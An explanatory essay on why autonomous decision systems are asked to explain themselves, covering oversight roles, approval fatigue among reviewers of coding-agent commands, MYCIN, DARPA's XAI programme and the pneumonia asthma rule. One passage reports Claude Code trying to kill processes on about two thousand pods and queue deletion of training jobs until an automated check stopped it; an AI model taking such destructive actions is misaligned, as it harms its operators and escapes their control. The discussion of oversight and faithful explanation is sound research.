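# Transparency and the Loss of Human Oversight: Why Autonomous Decision Systems Are Asked to Explain Themselves

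## What does it mean to give up oversight, and why would transparency matter?

In an autonomous decision system, decisions take effect without a person approving each one. Examples include filters that remove posts from a social network, credit models that refuse a loan before any clerk sees the file, and coding agents, which are language-model programs that write and run software commands. Organisations adopt such systems largely to save labour and time, but a person who no longer looks at each decision may not notice a bad one.

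Many of these systems are also opaque, meaning that people cannot follow how an input leads to a decision. Explainable AI is the research field that tries to make that process visible, or at least to give an account of it. Since the expert systems of the 1970s, researchers in the field have justified their work partly by arguing that people will not hand decisions to a machine they cannot question. That argument depends on a series of claims, some about psychology and some about engineering, and it fails if any of them is false.

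*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, separates prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. For example, a credit model predicts that an applicant has a one-in-ten chance of default. This leads to a recommendation to refuse, a person or a machine decides to follow it, and a letter goes out. A person still decides if the machine's part ends with the recommendation, but in an autonomous system the machine's output leads to the letter without a human decision. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, similarly define such systems as ones that carry out tasks that normally require human judgement, with no human input or oversight at the time.

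### Approving, watching, reviewing

Human oversight is a person's ability to understand, question, override or stop a system's decisions, before or after they take effect. Writers on the subject usually describe three roles. A person in the loop approves each decision. A person on the loop watches the system work and intervenes when something looks wrong. A person over the loop sets objectives and reviews aggregate results, such as monthly approval rates.

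The metaphor makes these arrangements look like points on one scale. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, replace it with a causal test of whether the process can produce an effective decision without the person. If it cannot, the person is a "gate". If it can, and the person is able to stop or change the result, the person is a "switch". If the overseer falls asleep, decisions pile up at a gate but all go through with a switch. By this test, a clerk who must sign every refusal is a gate, however little thought goes into the signature, while a clerk who has thirty seconds to veto a refusal is a switch. The two roles differ in kind, although older scales of automation place them next to each other.

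Periodic aggregate review, as Baum and Laux point out, corrects the system's future behaviour but leaves past decisions as they were. A lender that discovers in June that its model has turned away good applicants since January can retrain the model, but those applicants have already received their rejection letters. A delayed review can still change decisions that have not yet taken effect. If the lender holds all its letters until a Friday review, the reviewer can stop any of them.

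One person may hold all three positions towards the same machine. Baum and Laux give the example of a self-driving car that asks its driver to confirm lane changes, chooses its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene. The driver can influence the braking only beforehand, by adjusting its sensitivity.

A system can make more decisions, and make them faster, when people don't have to approve each one. The textbook describes a loan-servicing agent that drafts about three hundred proposals a day for a human reviewer, which leaves 96 seconds for each over eight hours without a break. *AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024) uses content moderation as its running example because the number of messages forces platforms to automate most of the work. For some tasks, human approval is impossible. Wood and Rebera note that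 no human is fast enough to intervene in high-frequency trading. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) therefore recommends case-by-case approval for discrete actions with long gaps between them, such as planning a trajectory.

How much an organisation loses by giving up individual checks depends on how well they worked, and evidence from coding agents suggests that people miss most dangerous actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of its requests for permission to act. Most of those requests are presumably harmless, so Anthropic also tested whether people would catch dangerous ones. A research vendor put 1,053 paid testers through coding sessions and, partway through each, replaced one request with a plainly dangerous command.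 The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more earlier requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. People guarding their own projects might do better than the testers, who worked in a test environment with none of their own code at stake, but that would not explain why the testers stopped fewer commands later in a session.

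Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, call this pattern "approval fatigue". *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications of language models, distinguishes ceremonial review, a formal sign-off, from substantive review, in which the reviewer questions the evidence and reasoning. Overload turns substantive review into ceremonial review. The system is then close to autonomous in practice, even though a person formally approves its decisions.

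Another of Anthropic's figures complicates this a little. Users reject 39% of the whole plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of single requests. The comparison is rough, because a plan offers more to disagree with, but it suggests that people do scrutinise machine proposals when the form and timing encourage it.

Watching has a different weakness, which the researcher Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. Mitchell and colleagues return to her point that the more a system can do by itself, the less its operator practises the task and follows the situation, so the operator is least ready to step in when it matters. Reviewing aggregates avoids the tedium of watching, but reviewers find harm to individuals late.

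Users move between these positions as they gain experience. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, a February 2026 news report on a study by Anthropic, describes experienced users who stop approving each step but interrupt the agent more often when something seems unusual. It also describes top users who let the agent run for more than forty minutes.

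Organisations can also divide the positions among several people. In a hospital example from *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a radiologist overrides individual readings, a clinical safety officer looks for patterns of error, and a governance committee restricts the tool to certain groups of patients.

### Opacity and its opposites

Wood and Rebera, following the scholar Jenna Burrell, distinguish opacity in practice from opacity in principle. A system is opaque in practice when someone could understand it but a particular user cannot, because they lack the training or because nobody has time to trace millions of connections. It is opaque in principle when no human, including its developers, can understand it, for example because its internal layers do not correspond to anything people can identify. They hold that almost any machine-learning system trained on large datasets is opaque in both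 ways.

Transparency is the degree to which people can learn how a system works and why it made a given decision. Designers have two main ways to provide it. The first is to build an interpretable model, which is simple enough for a person to read its decision rule directly, such as a points table for loan applications. The second is to keep a model that nobody can read and use a separate method to explain its decisions afterward. One such post hoc explanation is a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that would most change a classifier's output if altered.

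Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that researchers used the word "interpretability" for several things and seldom said which they meant. Lipton found three meanings for transparency alone. A model may be simulatable, meaning that a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. It may be decomposable, with an intuitive meaning for each input and parameter. Or people may understand the training algorithm, for instance well enough to prove that it settles on a single solution.

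A model can have one of these properties and lack the others. A linear model, which adds up weighted inputs, might have ten thousand inputs that engineers have combined and rescaled. Its training is well understood, but no person could do the sum by hand or say what each input stands for. Lipton therefore rejected the common claim that linear models are interpretable and deep neural networks are not. People can also misinterpret weights that are legible. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

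Designers can get post hoc explanations without giving up an accurate model. Lipton observed that people explain themselves similarly, since the way someone decides may differ from the way they later account for the decision. That difference also means an explanation can mislead. Admissions officers have attributed decisions to qualities such as "leadership" when this language disguised discrimination, and a method that designers tune to satisfy its audience could produce accounts just as plausible and misleading. An explanation's faithfulness is the degree to which it reports what actually produced the decision, and post hoc explanations are not automatically faithful.

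### The argument in four steps

With these terms the case for transparency as a condition of giving up oversight runs as follows.

1. Autonomy pays only if people stop checking each decision.
2. People and institutions will not stop unless improper, non-robust and unsafe actions are kept within limits.
3. Opacity prevents them from telling whether they are.
4. Explanations would let them tell.

If all four hold, opacity is a barrier to adoption and explanations would lower it. DARPA, the US military's research agency, based its explainable-AI programme on much the same reasoning.

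A system can commit one of the three kinds of bad action without the others. An improper action breaks a legal, ethical or organisational rule about how to decide, even if the prediction behind it is accurate. The textbook's loan-servicing agent has no field for gender, but it infers from a name that a customer is probably a woman and proposes harsher treatment than it would for a man at equal risk. A non-robust action is a failure on inputs that differ from those the system was trained or tested on. An image classifier may label a photograph correctly and then mislabel it after changes too small for a person to see. An unsafe action causes serious and often irreversible harm. During one long session inside Anthropic, Claude Code tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (units of running software) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of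 processors, but an automated check stopped it.

The claim that autonomy is useful only without case-by-case checking follows almost directly when the aim is to save labour, because checking also takes labour. But the claim does not hold for all benefits. A program that finds tumours a radiologist would have missed is worth having even if the radiologist reviews every scan.

Some interview evidence supports the idea that people keep control until they have confidence in the system. Almost all the practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) agreed that a human in the loop is the current default, and many expected a move towards supervision. One, speaking of the energy industry, said that as confidence grows "we can see how we can incrementally release the human". But in another interviewee's example, defence surveillance, better knowledge of the system would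 not remove the need for a human, because national law makes a human responsible for lethal decisions whatever the technology can do.

Lipton, discussing trust as being comfortable with "relinquishing control", offers one answer to what would keep bad actions "within limits". It matters which cases a model gets wrong, as well as how often it errs. If it errs on the cases that people also get wrong, people lose nothing by handing over control. If it errs on cases that people find easy, supervision is still useful even when the model is more accurate on average.

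Most of the dispute is over whether a system's opacity leaves its human overseers ignorant. Liu and Xu (2025) state in *Human-controllable AI* that humans can intervene effectively only when they can understand a system's decision-making. An example from Wood and Rebera shows that this is too strong. An opaque detector flags an unarmed person as a threat. A guard reviews the video and sees no weapon, so nothing further happens. The guard did not need to understand the detector to correct its mistake.

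Punzi and colleagues have a notation that shows why. They write an overseer's policy as a function

ρ_H : X × Y_M × Z × F_M → {accept, reject}

where X is the space of cases, Y_M the machine's possible outputs, Z the human's own expertise, and F_M the set of functions from which the machine's decision rule comes. When overseers have no access to the machine's workings, or ignore them, F_M drops out of the formula. Opacity thus removes one of four things an overseer could use. The guard managed with the other three, because the video settled the matter.

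The missing term matters more when the case itself offers little evidence of the right decision. No video shows, for example, whether a refused loan applicant would have repaid. The term also matters when nobody reviews individual cases. Wood and Rebera consider the same detector in a weapon that selects and engages targets by itself. Its users cannot correct a mistake after the fact. They also do not know which mistakes to expect, so they cannot restrict the weapon in advance to the conditions in which it works.

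Lipton raised the objection that if trust is simply confidence that a model will perform well, then a sufficiently accurate model has earned it and interpretability serves no purpose. He replied that people demand interpretability when test scores do not reflect a model's real consequences, which happens because conditions change after deployment and because ethics and legality are hard to express as a number to maximise. The third step is therefore conditional, since opacity keeps people ignorant only of the faults that their tests do not measure.

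The last step works only if the explanation is faithful and the overseer understands it and then acts on it. An interpretable model's explanation is faithful by construction, because the rule a person reads is the rule that produces the decision.

### One loan, with the rule and without it

Suppose a lender scores applicants like this:

score = 2 + 1 per year employed (up to 3) − 1.5 per missed payment − 2.5 for living in district X

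The lender approves applicants who score 3 or more. An applicant with three years' employment, no missed payments and an address in district X scores 2 + 3 − 2.5 = 2.5, so the system refuses the loan. The same person would score 5 if they lived outside district X.

| Years employed | Missed payments | District | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | X | 2.5 | refused |
| 3 | 0 | elsewhere | 5 | approved |
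| 1 | 0 | elsewhere | 3 | approved |
| 3 | 1 | elsewhere | 3.5 | approved |
| 3 | 2 | elsewhere | 2 | refused |

An overseer who can read the rule sees at once that the address decided this case. The refused applicant already has the best record the rule allows, since employment counts for at most three points and nobody can have fewer than zero missed payments. The highest possible score in district X is therefore 2.5, below the threshold. In effect, the rule bans the whole district, though it looks like a penalty that a good record might outweigh. If the lender is not allowed to decide by address, every refusal of an applicant who would have passed elsewhere is improper, and the overseer knows this from the rule, without waiting for a second application.

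The rule also lets the overseer find robustness faults by hand, by working out what would happen on inputs the lender has not yet received. For example, if a computer failure at a bank added one false missed payment to everybody's record, applicants outside district X with a clean history and one or two years in work would fall to 1.5 or 2.5, and the system would wrongly refuse them. Those with three years would still pass at 3.5.

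The word "refused" alone does not explain why the applicant was denied a loan. The cause could be a rule that ignores addresses and requires four years' employment, or it could be a clerical error. An experienced loan officer who read the applicant's file might find the refusal odd, but could not tell whether the problem was in this one case or in the policy. The officer could resubmit the file with a different address and see the result change, but only if they already suspected the address. A reviewer looking at many decisions together would eventually find that nobody in district X had ever received a loan, but only if someone had thought to sort the results by district.

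A post hoc explanation might help or hinder oversight, depending on whether it gives the real reason for the decision. In this case, "Refused because of address" would be faithful, while "Refused because of insufficient employment history" would sound ordinary but be false, since a fourth year in work would not have helped the applicant.

From the rule, the overseer can see the need to ask whether people in district X actually default more often, whether the district stands in for ethnicity, and whether the missed payments on file happened. The overseer needs other evidence to answer these questions.

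### Relying too much and relying too little

The four steps describe people who hold back from a system, but people also err by relying on one too much. Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 review of human use of automation provides a standard pair of terms for these two errors. Misuse is overreliance, in which people fail to monitor the automation or let it bias their decisions. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation that would have helped.

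In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See give examples of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when its automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the controllers' potential benefit.

Opacity is only one possible cause of disuse. Parasuraman and Riley identify false alarms as a common cause, and attribute them to designers who overlook how rare the fault is. If one reading in a thousand is a real fault, an alarm that catches every fault but also sounds on 1% of normal readings will give about ten false alarms for each true one. An operator who understands the alarm well may still switch it off because so many of its warnings are false.

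Lee and See distinguish trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour, and call trust well calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Too much trust can lead to misuse, and too little to disuse. By this standard, a good explanation should help people accept a system's output where it is sound and reject it where it is not. The loan rule does this for a careful reader, who can let it run for applicants outside district X but must overrule or change it for those inside. A vaguer message, such as "our model considers many factors", might make the same reader more willing to leave the system alone everywhere, including in district X.

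## Where did the demand for explanations come from?

In the 1970s a group at Stanford University developed MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on antibiotics for serious infections. It was an expert system, meaning that it applied rules its developers had collected from human specialists. At first the developers wanted explanations mainly for themselves. One of them, Edward Shortliffe, added a command that printed the rule the program was using at that moment, to help find bugs. The rule was printed in the programming language LISP. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter in the group's history of the project, recounts that people at the weekly meetings saw that an English version would partly justify the program's questions to a physician. The group then wrote a translator.

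A 1973 essay by Gorry, who was outside the Stanford group, turned this by-product into a research goal. Gorry discussed an MIT program that gave good advice on acute kidney failure, and argued that good advice was not enough. To use and improve such a program, experts had to be able to see the steps and facts behind a conclusion and correct any that were wrong. The Stanford group found this obviously right and thought it applied equally to physicians who only wanted advice, though they did not survey physicians about it until 1980.

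### How MYCIN answered "why" and "how"

MYCIN worked backward from a goal, such as identifying a bacterium. It searched for rules whose conclusions would meet the goal and then checked each rule's conditions. Any condition it could not yet confirm became a new goal, which it pursued through further rules or by asking the physician. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) describes the record MYCIN kept of this search, a "history tree" that listed each goal, the rules the program had tried, and whether each rule had succeeded or failed.

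In one example, the program asks whether the patient caught an infection in hospital, and the physician types WHY. The program displays the rule that needs the answer, which is used to find the organism's category. The program has already established that the organism is Gram-negative (the result of a standard staining test), rod-shaped, and able to live with or without oxygen. Under the rule, if the patient did not catch such an organism in hospital, there is "strongly suggestive evidence", with a weight of 0.8, that it belongs to the family Enterobacteriaceae. Typing WHY again moves one level up the tree, to the rule that uses the category to identify the organism. Typing HOW moves down the tree. The program cites another rule for the organism's use of oxygen, and for the stain it states that the physician gave the result in answer to an earlier question.

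The group could do this with little effort because they had built every rule from about sixty standard components, each with an English template. The explanations were translations of the rules themselves, so they were faithful.

The explanations were still limited, because MYCIN could show which rule it had applied but had no information about why the rule was true. A physician could learn that an infection acquired outside a hospital pointed to the Enterobacteriaceae, but not why the hospital setting made a difference. The group found this a particular problem in teaching, because students did not already know the medicine behind the rules.

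### Good advice that nobody used

Specialists assessed MYCIN's advice in three studies. In the first two, they knew the advice came from a computer, and they approved about 75% of it. *The Problem of Evaluation*, another chapter of the group's history, says this figure was hard to interpret because the developers did not know how often specialists would approve of one another's advice, and had some evidence that the evaluators were judging a computer more strictly than they would a colleague.

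The third study, *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979), removed both problems. It collected ten prescriptions for each of ten difficult meningitis cases. One was MYCIN's, one was the treatment the patient had actually received, and the others came from seven Stanford physicians and a medical student. Eight specialists from other institutions rated all hundred prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that a computer had taken part.

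The evaluators found 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, compared with an average of 55.5% for the five Stanford faculty members and 30% for the student. MYCIN covered every treatable infection, as did three of the faculty members and the original treatment. The best faculty member received only two fewer acceptable ratings than MYCIN, out of eighty, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that ten cases are few. The result is good evidence that MYCIN was about as good as the specialists, but weak evidence that it was better. The study did not test the value of explanations, because the evaluators saw only prescriptions.

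Physicians never used MYCIN in routine care because its developers, expecting them to reject it, never put it into service. By late 1978 it was a demonstration program. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, also from the group's history, gives reasons that have little to do with accuracy or opacity. Most physicians seemed satisfied with how they already chose antibiotics. To consult MYCIN they would have had to find a free terminal, log on, and type answers to a series of questions, many of them about laboratory results already stored on other Stanford computers. A consultation could take thirty minutes to an hour when the machine was busy. The project was also losing two of its infectious-disease experts, money for extending the medical knowledge was hard to find, and the researchers wanted to move on to new problems.

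The group designed its next system, ONCOCIN, to fit the routine of a cancer clinic where physicians already filled in a paper form at each chemotherapy visit. ONCOCIN put the form on a screen and worked out a treatment plan while the physician entered data. The process took five to seven minutes. The clinic began using ONCOCIN on a limited basis in May 1981.

MYCIN's history suggests that explanations are not sufficient for adoption. It can't show whether they are necessary, since nobody offered physicians a quick and convenient version without explanations. The developers had been convinced that earlier, purely statistical programs were rejected largely because they didn't explain their advice. They admitted that they had relied on intuition and could not prove this without a controlled study in a clinic.

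### What physicians said they wanted

In *An Analysis of Physicians’ Attitudes*, Teach and Shortliffe (1981) surveyed 146 physicians. Eighty-five had registered for a tutorial on medical computing at Stanford. The other 61 came from a random sample of 149 Stanford faculty and affiliated local physicians, a response rate of 41%. The physicians rated fifteen statements about what a computer consultant should be able to do, from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree).

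| A computer consultant should... | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| explain its diagnostic and treatment decisions | 1.42 |
| be portable and available at any time and place | 1.14 |
| display an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 |
| improve the cost efficiency of tests and therapies | 0.85 |
| learn automatically from medical experts | 0.84 |
| display common sense | 0.75 |
| simulate physicians' thought processes | 0.64 |
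| not reduce the need for specialists | 0.46 |
| demand little effort to learn or use | 0.35 |
| respond to voice commands | 0.26 |
| not reduce the need for paraprofessionals | 0.26 |
| reduce how much technical knowledge physicians must learn | −0.08 |
| never make an error in treatment planning | −0.25 |
| never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |
| become the standard for acceptable medical practice | −0.80 |

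Explanation was the top demand across groups. Academics and private practitioners had similar demands, as did people with and without computing experience. Twenty-nine researchers and other non-physicians at the tutorial also put explanation first, with a score of 1.78.

We cannot tell from the table whether physicians cared more about explanations than about accuracy. Its two statements about accuracy concern perfection, and a physician who disagrees that a system should "never" make an incorrect diagnosis may think that no consultant, human or machine, meets that standard. Teach and Shortliffe did not include a statement such as "should be right as often as a specialist", or ask physicians to choose between an accurate system that gave no reasons and a less accurate one that did. They therefore go beyond what they asked when they conclude that physicians will reject a system that offers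 advice dogmatically, however accurate it is.

The survey also measured opinions about systems that hardly any respondents could have used at work. MYCIN already met their top demand, but its developers shelved it because it was inconvenient. Ease of learning and use, which might have saved it, scored only 0.35. People may be poor judges of which features will determine whether they use a tool on a busy day.

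Half of the participants filled in the questionnaire again after the tutorial, which gave a small test of whether knowledge changes attitudes. Their average rating across the fifteen demands rose from 0.44 to 0.72, but the number of medical computing applications they found acceptable barely changed, from 5.8 to 6.0 out of eight. Learning more about the technology raised their standards but did not make them noticeably more accepting, although their acceptance was already high.

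Nearly all the respondents had some tie to Stanford, and more than half had chosen to attend a course on the subject. Teach and Shortliffe say in a footnote that they cannot generalise with certainty to physicians nationally, though in their recommendations they see no reason to expect that a national survey would differ much. The low response rate in the second sample also calls for caution, because physicians with no interest in computers may have thrown the form away.

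These physicians were also thinking about programs that would advise them, and they accepted programs that helped with clinical work more readily than ones that automated tasks they did themselves. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* justifies explanations partly because physicians are morally and legally responsible for acting on advice, so they must understand it and sometimes be persuaded by it. An autonomous system's explanations instead have to serve someone who reviews the decision later or decides beforehand what the system may do.

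### Why the rule trace disappeared

MYCIN's explanations depended on rules that people had written in medical terms. According to DARPA's call for research proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), such systems were expensive to build and often failed because the real world was too complex for them. Researchers had more success with machine learning, in which a program builds its own model from examples.

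A programmer can still print every calculation in a learned model, but a physician would find nothing recognisable as a reason in the printout, because nobody chose any of the model's numbers to stand for "Gram-negative" or "caught in hospital".

Gunning and Aha point out in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that the older systems' explanations also fell short of what users needed, because a summary of a program's inner workings is often not enough.

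### DARPA's programme

In its 2016 call, DARPA revived the Stanford group's intuition and applied it to autonomous systems. It predicted that machine learning would produce such systems with great benefits, but that their inability to explain their actions to users would limit their effectiveness. DARPA stated this as a premise, without citing evidence for it. The trade press took a similar view. AFCEA's *AI, Please Explain Yourself*, which draws on an interview with the programme's manager, David Gunning, attributes AI's unfulfilled potential in many critical applications to its opacity.

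The programme ran from May 2017 to 2021. Its stated aim was for users to "appropriately trust" AI systems, meaning that their trust should be well calibrated. DARPA chose two problem areas. In data analysis, a program flags items in large collections of video, text and other material, and an intelligence analyst decides which to pursue and which to dismiss as false alarms. In autonomy, a program learns to control a simulated vehicle such as a drone, and an operator decides how to use it on later missions.

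The autonomy problem is closer to the question of giving up oversight. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), a set of slides for prospective bidders, describes a drone that explains its behaviour in a review after the mission. The operator then "decides which future tasks to delegate". The explanation comes too late to change what the drone did, so it is useful only if it helps the operator predict what the drone will do next, perhaps in conditions its designers did not plan for.

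DARPA suggested three technical strategies:

- "Deep explanation" changes how a neural network learns, so that its internal features correspond to things people can name, or trains a second network to describe what the first is doing. A team at Raytheon BBN, for example, matched parts of a network to concepts such as wheels and handlebars, so that it could report that an object was a bicycle because it had both.
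- "Interpretable models" replace the network with something more structured, such as a short list of rules or a model of causes and effects.
- "Model induction" treats the existing model as a sealed box. The researcher varies the inputs, watches the outputs, and fits a simpler model that behaves in roughly the same way.

With model induction, the explanation describes an approximation of the original system, so it may be wrong about the system itself. The call even suggested that researchers might use "story generation" to "rationalize" plausible explanations of a system's reasoning, though these need not match how the system actually reasoned.

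Gunning also showed a chart that plotted learning techniques by predictive accuracy and explainability. Deep learning was at the accurate but opaque end, and decision trees, which sort cases through a series of simple tests, were at the other. The slide labelled explainability "notional", meaning that the chart illustrated an idea and did not report measurements. The text of the call put the trade-off more strongly, describing an "inherent tension" between the two. Other researchers dispute that designers must give up accuracy to get a readable model.

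Of the eleven teams that developed systems, five worked on data analysis, three on autonomy, and three on both. A twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation and worked out how to measure whether an explanation had succeeded. It distinguished between whether users are satisfied with an explanation, whether they can predict what the system will do, whether they perform their task better, and whether they rely on the system when they should. Earlier discussions had tended to conflate these, although a user can be satisfied with an explanation and still be unable to say when the system will fail.

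The Naval Research Laboratory served as the independent evaluator. As Gunning and Aha describe the plan, experiments would compare four conditions:

1. People use the new system without its explanations.
2. People use the same system with an explanation for every decision or action.
3. People use it with only part of each explanation.
4. People use a state-of-the-art system that cannot explain itself.

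Comparing the first two conditions isolates the effect of the explanations, because both use the same underlying system. The partial condition helps show which features of an explanation matter. The fourth condition covers the possibility that a team made its system easier to explain by making it less accurate. Explanations might then improve people's performance with that system but still leave them worse off than with the best opaque one.

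### What the user studies found

About 12,700 people took part in the programme's user studies. Roughly 10,800 worked through an experiment unsupervised, for example on a crowdsourcing website, and 1,900 did so with a researcher guiding them, according to *Explainable AI (XAI)*, Turek's DARPA slides from 2021.

Users preferred systems that explained their decisions to systems that gave decisions alone. This agrees with what the Stanford physicians had said forty years earlier, and these participants were using working systems. But explanations improved people's performance only when the task was hard enough for them to need help, and the effort of interpreting an explanation could make performance worse. Explanations helped more when the AI was wrong, and were particularly valuable in unusual cases. The finding about wrong AI decisions matters most for oversight, and later experiments have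 tested directly whether explanations help people catch errors. Turek's slides list these results briefly and without effect sizes, so they support the direction of each effect but not its practical importance.

Some projects did well by the programme's own measures. To explain a program that looks for collapsed lungs, a team from Rutgers University, working with GE Healthcare, showed radiologists examples of what the program had learned. In a user study, the radiologists were better at predicting the program's answer than at identifying the condition. They knew something about how the program behaves, but a radiologist also needs to know when its answer is wrong.

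Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, used a technique from explanation research to correct some of an image classifier's mistakes, without involving users. The technique compares the evidence behind a decision with the evidence the classifier acquired in training. In their tests, accuracy rose from 82.3% to 85.0% on photographs of birds, and by 1.4 percentage points each on dogs and aircraft.

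Some of the apparent demand for explanations could be a demand for influence over what the system does. Gorry had wanted experts to see a program's reasoning so that they could correct it. In the Berkeley team's work on self-driving cars, users gave the car advice as written rules, which changed how it drove. This improved safety and raised trust significantly more than explanations alone did, which suggests that being able to correct a system may matter to users at least as much as seeing its reasoning.

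### When would people let the AI decide?

One team in the programme, at Oregon State University, started with the question of delegation. In *From “No Clear Winner” to an Effective XAI Process*, Dodge, Anderson and colleagues wanted users to be able to say when they would want an AI to make decisions for them. They used strategy games with AI players trained through reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error with rewards.

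In the first study, 124 people with no training in AI watched a player choose which of four areas to attack. One group saw no explanations. A second saw saliency maps of what the player was attending to, a third saw bars showing the rewards it expected from each option, and a fourth saw both. Only the group that saw both explained how the player made its decisions significantly better than the group that saw no explanations. Participants' success at predicting the player's next move varied widely between situations, and no group showed signs of improving over fourteen decisions.

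The team wondered whether people struggled to understand the player because it had no coherent model of the game. They built a new player that planned several moves ahead and displayed its plans as a branching tree. In a comparison involving 22 students, those who saw the tree made 48 statements about the AI's reasoning that drew on the explanations, while those whose AI did not look ahead made 20. The study was small and qualitative, and students who made more statements about the AI did not necessarily judge it more accurately.

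The largest improvement came from changing what people did with the explanations. Participants had been spending much of their effort just working out how to assess an AI, so the researchers adapted the after-action review, which the US Army devised in the 1970s. Participants predicted what should happen over the next few rounds, watched the rounds, described what had happened, and studied the explanation to work out why. They then suggested changes to the AI's decisions. Predicting first was meant to stop them from simply going along with whatever the AI did.

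In the final experiment everyone had the same explanations, but only some people followed the review procedure. Those who did filed an average of 13.2 reports of flaws in the AI's reasoning, against 6.3 for the others. They also found a larger share of the ten known flaws, and a larger share of their reports were correct, so the procedure's questions did not just make them write more. An organisation that gives its staff explanations without a method for using them may therefore get much less from the explanations than it could.

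Dodge and colleagues measured how well people understood the AI and spotted its flaws, but not whether anyone would hand the game over to it. A person who finds twice as many flaws may well delegate less, or only in situations where the flaws do no harm. That could be the right response, because another project in the programme found that many game-playing agents that seemed to perform well were extremely brittle (*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, And Bad Mental Models*).

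## What goes wrong when an opaque system decides unchecked?

Opacity matters for oversight only if opaque systems have faults that ordinary tests miss. Developers usually test a model on held-out data, which they collect along with the training data but don't use for training. A high score is good evidence that the model gives the answers recorded in the data, but no evidence that it meets a requirement nobody recorded.

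Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) argue in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* that people need explanations when they cannot fully write down what they want from a system, a condition they call incompleteness. A lender may want fair decisions but have no definition of fairness precise enough to program, or it may guard against the biases it has thought of and miss others. Engineers may design a clinical system to control cholesterol and forget that some patients will not follow the treatment. The makers of a self-driving car cannot list every situation in which it might fail. In each case, someone who could follow the system's reasoning might notice a problem that the tests were not designed to find.

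Incompleteness is different from uncertainty. An estimate of a missile's position may be uncertain, but engineers can calculate how far off it is likely to be and allow for that. They cannot do the same for a requirement they have left out.

The argument does not cover every autonomous system. Doshi-Velez and Kim name ad servers, postcode sorting and aircraft collision avoidance as systems that act without human intervention and need no explanation. Either their mistakes matter little, or people have studied the problem and checked the system in real use thoroughly enough to trust it. The stakes in collision avoidance are high, so high stakes alone do not create a need for explanation. The argument also shows only that hidden faults are possible. It takes evidence to establish whether they occur and whether explanations find them.

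### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, a large project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk patients at home, which is safer for them and cheaper. Caruana, Lou and colleagues recount what happened and revisit the project's data in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015).

The usual measure of accuracy in such work is the AUC, which here is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. On one of the project's datasets, a neural network scored 0.86, while logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted factors, scored 0.77.

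The researchers also tried a less accurate program that learned readable rules. One of its rules was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. Asthma actually makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. The data showed who died after treatment, but the researchers needed to know who would be in danger without it. A program that followed the rule would have sent home patients with asthma who needed intensive care.

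Held-out data could not reveal the problem, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 11% of all pneumonia patients die, and that asthmatic patients die 5% of the time with intensive care but would die 25% of the time at home. A model that predicts a 5% risk for asthmatics is exactly right about the held-out asthmatics, because they got intensive care too. Correcting the figure to 25% would make the test score worse, and collecting more patients from the same hospitals would not help. Treating some asthmatics at home and counting the deaths would measure the risk directly, but Caruana and colleagues note that changing patients' care to get better data is usually unethical.

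Caruana (2022) points out that the uncorrected model suits a health insurer that wants to predict what will happen to patients under the usual care. It needs correcting before a hospital uses it to decide what care to give. In the terms used earlier, an accurate prediction would have led to an improper and probably unsafe decision.

The researchers were sure the neural network had also learned the asthma pattern, since it was trained on the same patients. They could have dealt with asthma, for example by retraining the network without asthmatic patients, but they rejected it because they could not tell what else it had learned. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for instance, might also have received intensive treatment and so appeared to be at low risk. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could correct that by changing a single weight.

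Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more accurate kind of readable model on 9,847 of the project's patients and tested it on another 4,352. It calculates a patient's risk of death as a sum:

risk score = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ is a baseline, each fⱼ is a curve for one of 46 facts about the patient, such as age or temperature, and each fᵢⱼ is a grid for one of ten pairs of facts. A doctor can view each curve and grid as a picture. On these patients, the model was also at least as accurate as random forests, an opaque method that combines many decision trees. Its AUC was 0.857, against 0.846 for random forests and 0.843 for logistic regression.

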